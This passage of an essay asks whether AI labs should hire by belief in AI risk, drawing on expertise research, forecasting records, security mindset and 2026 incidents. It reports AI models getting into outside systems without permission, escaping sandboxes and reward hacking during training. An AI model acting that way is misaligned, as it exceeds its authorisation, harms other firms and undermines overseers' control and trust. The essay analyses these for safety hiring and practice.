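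Some neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it. Long-term political forecasters don't meet it either. Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's finding that experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

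People who build language models can develop good judgement about some parts of their work because they get quick feedback and a lot of practice. A mistake in the code or the data often shows up within days, and after hundreds of training runs an engineer may sense that one is going wrong before being able to say why. Engineers have had no such practice at predicting human extinction, so a hunch about p(doom), whether Hinton's or LeCun's, is closer to a long-term political forecast than to a nurse's diagnosis.

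Philosophers are trained in analysing arguments, and their colleagues are quick to tell them when a conclusion doesn't follow. But unless they work with neural networks, they don't get the same correction when they are wrong about them. A reader might therefore trust Bostrom on whether a machine with almost any final goal would have a reason to resist interference, but not on whether a particular training method will produce a machine with goals.

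Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking money owed to a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Neither the experts nor the people watching them can easily tell where their skill ends, and confidence is a poor guide because a baseless hunch feels the same as a sound one. A brilliant model builder who feels sure that a system is safe may or may not be skilled at judging safety.

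This argument applies only to intuition. People without intuition for a subject can still check a written argument step by step, and some questions about AI risk can now be answered quickly. Staff who test models find out within weeks whether a sandbox contained a model or whether a model cheated, so they can become good at predicting such things. That skill helps them predict the early stages of a possible catastrophe, but not later developments, such as whether governments would respond in time.

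Interviewers also have reason to doubt their own intuitions. When Kahneman served in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein also cite a list of professions whose experienced members perform poorly, and it includes people who select staff.

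In such cases a fixed rule often does better than a person's judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared people's judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgements were better in 63 studies, people's judgements were better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. A hiring panel would probably do better if it set every applicant the same tasks and scored them the same way, rather than letting each interviewer decide how much it matters that an applicant laughed about extinction.

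### Experts outside their field

Experts sometimes make confident judgements about controversies outside their own fields. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing, which is also the title of a 2019 paper by Nathan Ballantyne. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, considers such judgements unreliable. A model builder who confidently claims that society would notice a dangerous system and stop it is trespassing, because that is a claim about companies and governments. So is a philosopher who confidently claims that training will make models deceptive.

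Everyone who estimates existential risk from AI is working partly outside their expertise, because the estimate takes some knowledge of machine learning, computer security, pathogens and politics, and nobody has mastered all of them. A rule against giving opinions outside one's field would silence everyone who states a p(doom), including people who put it at zero. It is more useful to ask which step of the argument a person's training covers. Hinton and LeCun both know neural networks extremely well, so their opinions on what such networks can learn deserve extra weight, but neither has special authority on how a government would behave in a crisis.

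A minister choosing an adviser may have no relevant training. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence such a person can use: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

Several of these don't help much in choosing between LeCun and Bengio, who shared the same prize and both have ready answers to their critics. Levy points out that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who debates badly. Interests matter, but both sides have them. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a reason to discount both reassurance from people who own shares in an AI company and alarm from people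 whose salaries come from donors who fear AI.

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing that this expert believes the claim should raise an undecided listener's confidence in it from 50 to 75 per cent. Agreement from a second expert who is equally reliable and fully independent should raise it to 90 per cent, while agreement from a blind follower should leave it at 75.

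In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Levy makes the more practical complaint that scientists rely on one another all the time, and usually rightly, so an outsider can't tell when they are doing it too much. Researchers worried about AI risk may have taken their views from the same few writers or colleagues, and so may those who dismiss it.

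Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to an outsider, because anyone can eventually check the answers to some questions that only experts can answer now. For example, few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know.

### Who has been right so far

Forecasts of extinction are unusually hard to score, because nobody would be left to score a correct one and each year without extinction is only very weak evidence against the forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent over a decade, spread evenly, expects about a 99 per cent chance of surviving any one year. One has to judge forecasters by how they did on shorter-term questions.

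Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's past predictions in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement using a deep insight to build an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, and developers went on to need enormous amounts of both. But Hanson also praised CYC, a project that now looks like a dead end.

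Garfinkel also objects to Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's opinion, the arguments still had important gaps. By 2022, Yudkowsky was writing as if doom were virtually certain. Garfinkel takes the risk seriously himself, and put it at a low to middle single-digit percentage for this century. He concludes only that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to other intelligent people who have thought about the subject for a long time. He admits that he cherry-picked his examples and that a complete list would reflect better on Yudkowsky.

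Some readers thought it unfair to hold forecasts Yudkowsky made at 20 against him, especially as he had publicly disowned his views from that period and had called the 2001 date a guess. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age start an organisation because they expect a new technology to kill everyone within about a decade. He has a point, because the early belief is so similar to the later one. But his point would be weaker if Yudkowsky had learned from the mistake, and the two sides disagreed about whether he had.

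One commenter made the more basic objection that thinkers who break new ground nearly always have mixed records, and that many people with clean records have never made a big claim. The commenter would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give great weight to the general direction of his thought. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities. That distinction is useful to an employer, because a team choosing research problems benefits from someone who notices dangers early, even if they exaggerate, while a committee deciding whether to release a model needs reliable probabilities.

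Sceptics have tended to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how fast AI would improve. In 2015 Ng was reassured by how bad machine translation was, but it is now good. LeCun's claim in October 2024 that the best AI could not reason or plan was out of date within two years. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was also substantially underestimating AI progress.

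That finding counts against people who dismiss the risk because they expect slow progress. It matters much less to LeCun's argument that intelligent machines would not want to dominate, since someone can misjudge how fast models improve and still be right about how they will behave. It also doesn't vindicate everyone who worries, since Yudkowsky's early predictions gave dates that were far too soon.

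Critics on both sides have picked out the most striking mistakes. A fair comparison would need to include every dated forecast each person made, even the dull ones that came true, and give more weight to the difficult ones. Yudkowsky has himself praised Amodei for predicting that simply making language models bigger would keep improving them, when many people doubted it.

A laboratory could keep such records for its own staff. Before each round of safety tests, it could ask them to write down how likely the new model is to cheat or break out of its sandbox, and score their answers afterwards. If someone gives 100 such events a 10 per cent chance each and about ten of them happen, those estimates are well calibrated, whatever the person's p(doom). The staff would also get the practice and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill.

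## What temperament suits AI research

A good forecasting record shows that someone can judge a risk when asked about it, but not that they would spot a danger nobody had mentioned or stop an experiment they were enjoying. Those things depend more on temperament, a person's lasting habits of attention and feeling. Yudkowsky once wanted almost impossibly brilliant recruits. Security experts praise suspicion, while many of the people who built modern AI were very curious and had a tinkerer's confidence. Psychologists who study oil companies recommend feeling slightly uneasy all the time.

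### A page meant to scare people away

In 2003, when he was 24, Yudkowsky wrote *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, a web page for people who hoped to join his institute's future programming team. A seed AI is one that can improve its own design. One reader recalled several pages saying that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Yudkowsky wrote that decent hackers could handle tasks with little connection to the deep problems, but that there might be few "slots for nongeniuses". He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but said it need not disqualify an applicant permanently because he would not hold "reckless youth" against anyone.

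He said he wrote much of this "for the express purpose of scaring people away". He thought it was true, but also obvious to anyone with the right sense of what was at stake, and he expected the people he would eventually hire to need only a hint. The page therefore favoured readers who already thought as he did.

The page was still putting people off 14 years later. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, Jeff Kaufman (2017) describes talking to machine-learning researchers, many of whom did not know that anyone was trying to reduce the risks from superintelligence. One who did know had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything connected with him, including effective altruism. This researcher gave the page as an example and said a crank had clearly written it. Kaufman admits he first took it for a parody. He also quotes the institute's claims that Flare, a programming language it had tried to develop,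 would solve problems that no other language realistically could. By 2003 Yudkowsky expected to use Java, an ordinary commercial language, instead.

Kaufman asked Yudkowsky whether he would retract the page or saw it as more like an old scientific paper that had aged badly. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like the old paper. The researcher was probably too quick to write off an institute over something its founder wrote at 24. But Yudkowsky made a similar inference in 2008, when he judged an AGI builder's ability by the man's creationism. Kaufman points out that the page is much easier to evaluate than Yudkowsky's later work, which may be why people judge him by it.

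By December 2009 the same institute was worried about scaring away too many people. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (SIAI was the institute's name at the time) complains that brilliant people had not applied because they doubted their own ability. "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it," it says. It asks such people to apply and let the institute say no, because looking at an extra application takes far less effort than losing a capable person would waste. It seeks people who get things done, seriously aspire to rationality and are passionate about reducing existential risk. It also welcomes anyone whose differences from the institute's usual followers might help them notice what the others had missed.

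Asking for this passion was a kind of belief test, though a reasonable one for a charity that existed to reduce the risk. A Swedish programmer who had spent the previous summer at the institute said that fellows did not have to agree with its particular beliefs, and that people discussed disagreements thoroughly.

Several people replied that the 2003 page had discouraged them. Yudkowsky evidently answered that the page described only the people who would write the final AI and needed updating. He added that the organisers could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

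His distinction makes sense, because a careless person who helps write a self-improving AI might do permanent harm, whereas a careless visiting fellow might spoil a conference paper. But frightening readers is a poor way to be strict, because it selects for boldness rather than ability. Suppose 1,000 people read such a page, 100 of them could do the job, and half of the able readers and half of the others are bold enough to apply. The institute gets 500 applications, 50 of them from able people. The proportion of able people is still one in ten, and the institute has lost half the people it wanted. The page helps only if able people are bolder than the rest. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2017 when he wrote, "The overconfident don't care what you decide," and advised people who doubt their own talent not to hold back out of modesty.

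In the same discussion, an 18-year-old who had left school asked how to become useful. The organiser replied that reducing existential risk takes an unusual ability to weigh evidence fairly despite strong emotions, and the ability to feel and act on conclusions about distant, abstract things. She warned that the second ability helps only people who have the first, since a poor thinker who acts on abstract conclusions can make matters worse. An employer who looks for passion should therefore check for judgement first.

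### Suspicion as a skill

In *The Security Mindset*, computer security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to post to the manufacturer, which would then send the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone would send ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anybody he named. In another example, a student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her surname. Most customers would be pleased by the convenience, but someone with a security mindset wonders who else could have taken the car.

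Schneier suspects that cryptography is much easier to teach than this habit. But he praises a University of Washington course in which students wrote security reviews of everyday things such as traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. Another professor set a test that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat.

In the fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky distinguished two ways of thinking about security. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Security mindset, which is rarer, means noticing which assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesigning the system to depend on fewer of them.

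His main example is a computer that checks passwords. If it keeps a list of everyone's passwords, a thief who reads the list can log in as anybody. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the list in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer still has to decrypt the passwords to check them, so an attacker may be able to trick it into decrypting them.

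Hiding more keys adds less protection than it seems to. If a thief had a 10 per cent chance of finding each of seven hidden keys, and the chances were independent, the thief would have a 1 in 10 million chance of finding all seven. But a single bug that lets the thief read the whole disk would expose all of them. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a bug, the risk is at least 5 per cent however many keys the programmer hides.

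A programmer with a security mindset stops storing the passwords and stores a hash of each one instead. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but impractical to turn back into it. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Anyone who steals the file gets only hashes, which the computer will not accept as passwords. The programmer still protects the file in case the hash turns out to have a weakness, but the system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

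Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AGI. He once discussed measuring how fast an AI system was improving, so that it could not go too far overnight unwatched. The person he was talking to thought it unlikely that an AGI would gain power that quickly. Yudkowsky replied that programmers should make the system suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more, so that they would not have to guess the speed. He acknowledged that this could fail because of some other mistake, but he preferred that problem to a design that was dangerous even when it worked as intended.

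The security mindset does not require any particular p(doom), since two engineers who disagree completely about how fast AI will improve could both accept this design. LeCun, who does not fear extinction, showed some of this mindset when he complained about leaky sandboxes. Someone with a high p(doom) may lack it and spend years adding keys.

Schneier's essay annoyed some engineers, who said that good engineers already study failure. One mentioned Henry Petroski's book on that theme, *To Engineer Is Human*. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly plan for floods, lightning and heavy loads, while security people plan for someone who makes a system fail on purpose. He added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because accidents can be far more common than attacks.

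It therefore matters whether failures in AI are more like accidents or attacks. Yudkowsky imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and supposes that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input has a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of triggering the fault, so the fault would never appear by accident, but someone who understood the program might find such an input deliberately. Yudkowsky argues that any process that searches for particular results can find these inputs, even without malice. Training an AI is a search of this kind, because it keeps whatever scores well, including ways of cheating that the designers never imagined. That is a good reason for a frontier laboratory to want some security-minded people, whatever they think about extinction.

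The habit also has drawbacks. One of Schneier's readers thought that anyone who considered every possible threat all the time would lead a crippled life. A course page, *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, warns students that the mindset can make people paranoid, so that they see the strangest risks in every situation. Its remedy is threat modelling, which means working out what needs protecting, from whom, and how an attack might happen. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his dialogue, Yudkowsky himself says that a smart person with ordinary paranoia may be able to protect a simple system by looking up the standard precautions. He thinks the deeper skill matters when a system is so new that its builders have to invent the precautions.

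### Builders and tinkerers

People who only looked for flaws would build very little. A builder makes a rough version, finds what is wrong with it and fixes it. This takes some optimism, because most early versions fail. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of working, someone who gives up after one failure has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, while someone willing to make ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance. Language models came from this kind of persistence rather than from a theory of how minds work.

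The calculation looks worse if a failure can do permanent harm. If each attempt also has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreparable disaster, ten attempts carry nearly a 10 per cent chance of one. A builder's optimism suits someone whose failed training runs only waste money, but it is a poor guide to releasing a system when a failure might leave no chance to try again. Ng's comparison between AI and aviation is a builder's argument and has the same limit.

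Curiosity can keep people working even when they have little hope of success. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) describes how Hinton tinkered for decades with ever bigger neural networks. It also shows him inspecting the remains of a bonfire that had cracked the stone beneath it and softened a metal mesh, which he calls "something to be proud of". At 77 he told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had wanted to understand how the brain learns and had "sort of failed at that"; today's AI came out of that work as a side effect.

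But a curious person may find it hard to stop. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, said that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. NextDraft's *Sweet Surrender* notes that Hinton often paraphrased this remark. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) reports that Hinton told Bostrom he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". At the time, he did not expect AI to arrive before 2070. By the time he left Google in 2023, he had stopped using Oppenheimer's line.

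Building a technology first and arguing about what to do with it afterwards, as Oppenheimer described, is safe only if the argument can still change something. The scientists at Los Alamos had little say over the bomb once it worked. Hinton could still warn people in 2023 but could not take back the methods he had published.

Curiosity is just as useful in safety work. A model sometimes gives a strange answer that doesn't matter in itself and that a busy engineer could reasonably ignore. An engineer who is curious about why it happened may find a fault that nobody was looking for.

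### Two kinds of caution in 1939

Telling a laboratory to hire cautious people is not very helpful, because caution can mean being slow to believe in a danger or quick to prepare for it. In 1939, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, two physicists at Columbia University, disagreed about which of these was cautious.

That January Szilard heard that a German chemist, Otto Hahn, had found that uranium atoms can split. He realised that if each split released neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls asking a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that they should keep the idea secret from Germany. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per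 cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying, he would get excited.

Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the 10 per cent and still disagreed about what to do. Fermi's caution suits someone reporting a scientific result, who should not claim more than the evidence shows, while Szilard's suits someone deciding on precautions, who cannot wait for proof. An AI evaluator might need both, reporting that a model is probably not deceptive but still recommending that the laboratory guard against deception.

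They soon had evidence. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons within an afternoon. Fermi's experiment worked poorly until he borrowed their neutron source, and then it gave the same result. Both groups wrote papers and asked the journal to hold them back. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller outvoted him, and he accepted the decision.

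The agreement collapsed when they learned that Frédéric Joliot's group in France had already announced the same discovery. Fermi now saw no point in secrecy. Szilard wanted to keep their results secret, expecting Joliot to agree to do the same once he found that others knew his results and he did not know theirs. The head of the department eventually decided to publish, partly because Rabi wrongly believed that the results had leaked to Illinois, where Szilard had sent them to a colleague who had promised to keep them secret. That year, German physicists took the idea of a chain reaction to their War Office. Szilard had been right to worry, but keeping results secret was useless unless his rivals did the same.

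The story appeals to people who worry about AI, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells it in support of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. But people remember it because the chain reaction worked. The story is Szilard's own account, and he also describes hunches that failed. In 1938 he suspected that indium might split, spent two weeks testing it, and found that it didn't. On 21 December, weeks before he heard about uranium, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he could not make the process work. A laboratory that hired only people like Szilard would face many false alarms and need someone like Fermi to help sort them out.

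Fermi and Szilard then worked together, and in the spring both were inclined to think uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. A visitor, George Placzek, told them they were wrong and suggested using helium instead of water. Fermi found this impractical and joked about it. Szilard wasn't enthusiastic about helium either, but he took the criticism seriously, dropped water at once and began to think about graphite. Fermi used graphite in the first working reactor, in December 1942.

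### Chronic unease

Managers of oil rigs and power stations face a milder version of the problem. Their work is dangerous, but accidents are rare, so they can easily become complacent. The psychologist James Reason popularised the term "chronic unease" in 1997 for a lasting wariness towards risk. He warned that after a long time without accidents people "forget to be afraid".

Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014), in *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, tried to find out what the term meant. They searched the research literature and found descriptions of it in only nine articles. They sorted the descriptions by theme and identified five components:

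- pessimism, or expecting things to go wrong;
- a propensity to worry, which is an emotional reaction to possible failure;
- vigilance, or staying alert to signals for long periods;
- requisite imagination, the ability to anticipate what might go wrong;
- flexible thinking, which helps people solve problems creatively.

Pessimism and worry are personality traits, while the other three are mental abilities, so a gloomy person fits only part of the description. Someone who expects disaster but cannot imagine how it would happen will not be much help in preventing it.

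In *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, Fruhen and Flin (2016) interviewed 27 senior managers in energy companies. The managers mentioned flexible thinking most often, followed by pessimism. They described unease as good for safety, both good and bad for their teams, and bad for business and for themselves. If unease is also bad for business at AI companies, a laboratory racing its competitors has a financial reason to promote calmer people.

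This is weak evidence that unease prevents accidents. The nine articles show what researchers meant by the term, the interviews record managers' opinions of their own behaviour, and none of the studies compared the accident records of uneasy and relaxed managers. The sponsor was an oil and gas company that already encouraged "respectful unease" in its staff.

In *Enhancing Safety Performance*, Flin suggests that a "modicum" of unease is desirable in managers, because a manager with too little ignores warning signs, while one with too much may panic, change their mind repeatedly or become ill. The best amount probably differs from person to person. She bases this on an older theory of how people make decisions under stress, rather than on measurements of managers. She thinks the idea may be more useful for selecting managers than for training them.

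Flin adds that extreme anxiety can mean either that the manager is unsuited to the job or lacks support, or that the workplace really is out of control. An AI company with a very frightened safety researcher should consider both possibilities before deciding that the researcher is the problem.

This kind of unease is about the work at hand. A rig manager can worry about a pressure gauge without having an opinion on the fate of humanity, and an AI engineer with a p(doom) of 1 per cent could be just as alert to a badly built sandbox. Someone with a p(doom) of 50 per cent may be thinking so much about the next decade that they miss the sandbox's flaws.

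Knowing about safety may also matter less than people assume. In *Safety intelligence*, Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues (2013) asked 76 people who reported directly to the heads of European air traffic organisations what makes such a chief executive good for safety, and also interviewed nine senior managers. Social competence and safety knowledge stood out. But *Skills, knowledge and senior managers' demonstrations of safety commitment* (Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues, 2014) compared managers' skills with their behaviour and found that those who knew more about safety did not show more commitment to it. Those who considered more issues and sources of information when solving a problem did. Showing commitment is not the same as preventing accidents, but the result is a reason to watch how applicants tackle a problem as well as ask what they know.

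### One person or a team

Hardly anyone is suspicious, confident, curious and slightly uneasy at the same time. A programmer commented under Schneier's essay that he was in charge of both development and security at his own company, and had to do them on separate days because doing both in one day gave him a headache. He signed the comment Emmett Shear, the name of the man who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023. A larger organisation can assign the two jobs to different people.

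Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations that do hazardous work with few accidents, describe habits that suit a whole organisation. According to Flin, these habits include a preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and willingness to defer to experts. Even if most of its staff are cheerful, a company can build some of these into its routines, for example by reviewing every near miss. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, similarly recommends that managers keep questioning whether they are doing enough, regardless of the statistics.

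Small oddities deserve attention because they show that someone's picture of the system is wrong. CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* describes companies that sent emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com and assumed that replies went nowhere. A man registered the domain and began receiving bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Someone preoccupied with failure at one of those companies would have asked where the replies were going.

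The password example shows a weakness in dividing the work. If builders design the system first and call in a suspicious colleague at the end, the colleague may only be able to suggest another hidden key. Replacing the stored passwords with hashes means changing the design, which is much easier at the start. At least one person with a security mindset should therefore help design the system.

The builders also have to listen to whoever checks their work. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the security expert advises programmers who lack the deeper skill to ask a professional to check their reasoning, "And then actually listen." Suppose a checker finds 80 per cent of the serious flaws in a system, but the builders repair only half of those, or 40 per cent of the total. A second, equally good checker working independently would raise the share found to 96 per cent, but the share repaired only to 48 per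 cent. Repairing everything the first checker found would raise it to 80 per cent.

A laboratory that selects for cultural fit, as Mowshowitz says Anthropic does, may find it hard to keep a mix of temperaments. Interviewers tend to like people who resemble them, so confident builders can easily turn down an awkward sceptic who would have found a flaw in their work. A company of worriers can make the same mistake with a builder who would have tested whether the worry was justified.

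The person who approves a model's release receives everyone else's reports and has to notice when a reassuring one rests on an unchecked assumption. That person needs some unease of their own, because a colleague's anxiety is easy to ignore when a launch is close. An engineer who improves training methods can be as optimistic as they like, as long as someone else has the authority to stop the training run.

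## Whether belief changes conduct, and what other hazardous professions test

An employer who wants someone willing to stop a training run might choose a person who fears an AI catastrophe. That makes sense only if such people work more safely than others. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing individual researchers. But in 2026 four companies disclosed or confirmed similar accidents, although their leaders differ a good deal in how seriously they take existential risk.

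### Similar accidents at four companies

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had caused the incident at Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had got into real computer systems without permission, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests of an Anthropic model. Soon afterwards Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google also confirmed that its models had reached outside systems without permission.

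The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Zuckerberg did not sign the statement, and for years his chief AI scientist was LeCun, who has no fear of extinction from AI. Having a worried leader evidently did not prevent this kind of accident.

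Worry about AI risk did not make Anthropic quick to notice its own incidents, either. The earliest, in April, went undetected for about three months. The office of Rep. Casar, a critic of the company in Congress, pointed out that Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic has since admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It also disclosed a lapse in the area its staff talk about most. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

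The best evidence that belief changes conduct is what Anthropic did before it had any public incident to answer for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company threw away three days of training after a model showed signs of reward hacking, or finding ways to score well without doing the task. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. One would hope for such decisions from people who take the danger seriously, but the only evidence for them is the company's own account.

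After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it delayed pretraining of its next model.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In August it stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks (Miranda, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, 2026). It paused training again in September, for 11 days, after an internal model reached the internet without permission (Exame, *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet*, 2026). It told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (NDTV, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After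 Cyber Incidents*). It also held back one version of its Astra model because that version was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. It released a newer version in November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

These pauses cost money, so they are better evidence of seriousness than a speech. But fear of extinction may not have caused them. A company whose leaders found the risk absurd would also have reason to stop tests that break into other firms' computers, if only to avoid being sued.

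### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that promise in February 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar promises, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The usual argument for dropping the pledge is that a careful company that stops alone gives the lead to a careless one. But companies are most tempted to skip precautions when their rivals are close, so a pledge that lapses under competition would lapse just when the public most needs it.

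Anthropic's leaders changed their commitment even though they were still worried about AI, presumably because they thought competition had changed how they should respond to the risk. This makes it harder to argue that worried people can be relied on to stop.

Anthropic paused parts of its work several times in the months after it withdrew the promise. Those pauses lasted weeks and covered only some of its training, whereas the old policy could have required a halt of any length. Even so, they are a reason not to treat a written pledge as a reliable forecast of what a company will do.

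### What the comparison leaves out

The four companies ran different numbers of dangerous tests. A careful laboratory that ran 10,000 tests, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of an escape, would expect two escapes, while a careless one that ran 500 tests, each with a 1 in 500 chance, would expect one. Without knowing how many tests each company ran, an outsider can't work out a rate.

A company also has to look for incidents before it can disclose them. Anthropic found its three incidents by going back through old transcripts, and a competitor that never searched would have a cleaner record. Some of the fault lay outside the companies. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company, and Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment. Such accidents may reflect how carefully a company supervises its contractors more than what it believes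 about superintelligence.

Competition affects how long a company can afford to stop training models. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. It would therefore owe some $414 billion even if it stopped training. A company with smaller bills could pause for longer even if its leaders were less worried about AI risk.

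Even a fair comparison of companies would be a poor guide to hiring, because a belief test would be applied to individuals. A better study would compare people within one company. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its automated warnings about faulty training environments. It could ask those reviewers for their p(doom) and check whether the more worried ones made this mistake less often. The reviewers do the same job under the same managers, so differences in money and competition between companies would not distort the result. If worried reviewers made the mistake just as often, in a sample of several dozen reviewers with hundreds of decisions each, the case for a belief test would be much weaker, at least for that job.

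### Ratings from outside

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fullest independent comparison of companies, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C, and Meta with a D+. Mistral, a French company, came last with an F. According to the index, its leaders downplay and "at times" dismiss frontier risk.

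That ranking seems to support a belief test, but part of it is circular. The index gives credit for engaging publicly with extreme risk and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so leaders who voice worry raise their company's score by doing so. Axios reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Russell and Krueger are among them. Mistral replied that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and all four finished in the bottom half.

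The grades for risk assessment avoid some of this problem because they concern tests companies have run, rather than promises or opinions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and Mistral an F. So the companies whose heads signed the 2023 statement also did more testing. But they are among the richest and most closely watched AI companies, which could explain the difference even if belief had no effect.

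Musk's xAI is the clearest exception. He has warned about AI for more than a decade and backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but the company failed overall, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The Future of Life Institute concluded that what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public is "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Interviewers should expect what applicants say about extinction to be similarly unreliable.

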